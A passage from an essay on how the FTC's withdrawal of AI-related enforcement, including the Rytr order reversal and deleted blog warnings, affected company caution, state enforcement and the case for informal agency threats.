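Broader theories of unfairness survived less well. Proskauer, another law firm, considers Rytr the clearest example of reversal and says that the FTC is now less willing to bring cases about speculative downstream harm. Much of what Atleson wrote about manipulation and foreseeable risk relies on unfairness. The 2026 proposal on accuracy shows that the new leadership also has an expansive theory, but it concerns deception.

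States and private plaintiffs also gave companies reason to stay cautious. Texas had settled with the hospital AI company Pieces Technologies six months before the FTC deleted its posts, so state enforcement was already under way. It grew afterwards, with joint letters to chatbot companies and then the suits against OpenAI, and shareholder suits over AI increased too. The White House also tried to restrain the states. EPIC points out that the Action Plan would have federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding funding.

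### Did companies relax?

Companies have little reason to announce that they have dropped a precaution, so any loosening would be harder to see than the original compliance. It would also be hard to attribute to the deletions, which came within weeks of a new president, a new chairman and an executive order on AI. Any of these could have changed what companies did.

Law firms, at least, did not tell their clients to relax. In June 2026 Proskauer wrote that companies should not assume reduced scrutiny, and two months later DiResta described the agency's posture as narrower "but not passive". But law firms earn money when clients are cautious, so they have reason to pass on a warning faster than its withdrawal.

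The earlier example also suggests that withdrawing a warning does not simply undo its effects, because the false claim would return before the honest one. The company that dropped a false claim would go back to it if it put the chance of FTC action below 4%, and deleting the warning could easily have that effect. The company that gave up an honest $300,000 claim for fear of a $50 million loss would return to it only if it put the chance of a mistaken case below 0.6%, and the deletion is unlikely to reassure it that much.

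### Is easy reversal a virtue?

Tim Wu saw it as an advantage of agency threats that an agency can usually withdraw them, but Jerry Brito doubted that agencies would risk their reputations by doing so. The FTC's record in 2025 suggests that agencies will withdraw threats when the reputation at risk is someone else's.

Wu's argument works best when an agency withdraws a warning because it has learned something. The FTC's reversals followed an election, and the agency did not cite any discovery about writing tools, detectors or open models. Ferguson and Wu both started from the premise that nobody understands the technology yet, but Wu concluded that the agency should threaten and Ferguson that it should wait. A developer cannot tell from the state of the technology which view the next chairman will hold.

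This makes it harder for companies to plan further ahead than the next election. A safeguard may take years to build into a product, and a careful company will be reluctant to pay for one that only the current officials want. It will tend to follow the advice that both parties accept, such as having evidence for advertised figures, and take the rest less seriously. Warnings about newer dangers, which Wu most wanted agencies to issue, then have the least influence.

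If the 2024 theory was wrong, the quick reversal in Rytr's case benefited the company by limiting a mistaken order to one year instead of twenty. But this was the most formal of the reversals, with a vote, a published explanation and a named legal standard that critics can challenge. The deletions were the easiest and came with no reasons. Critics of informal statements usually complain that agencies skip the required procedure when they issue them. Agencies also skip it when they withdraw them, and a one-sentence label of the kind the FTC used under Biden would fix much of that problem.
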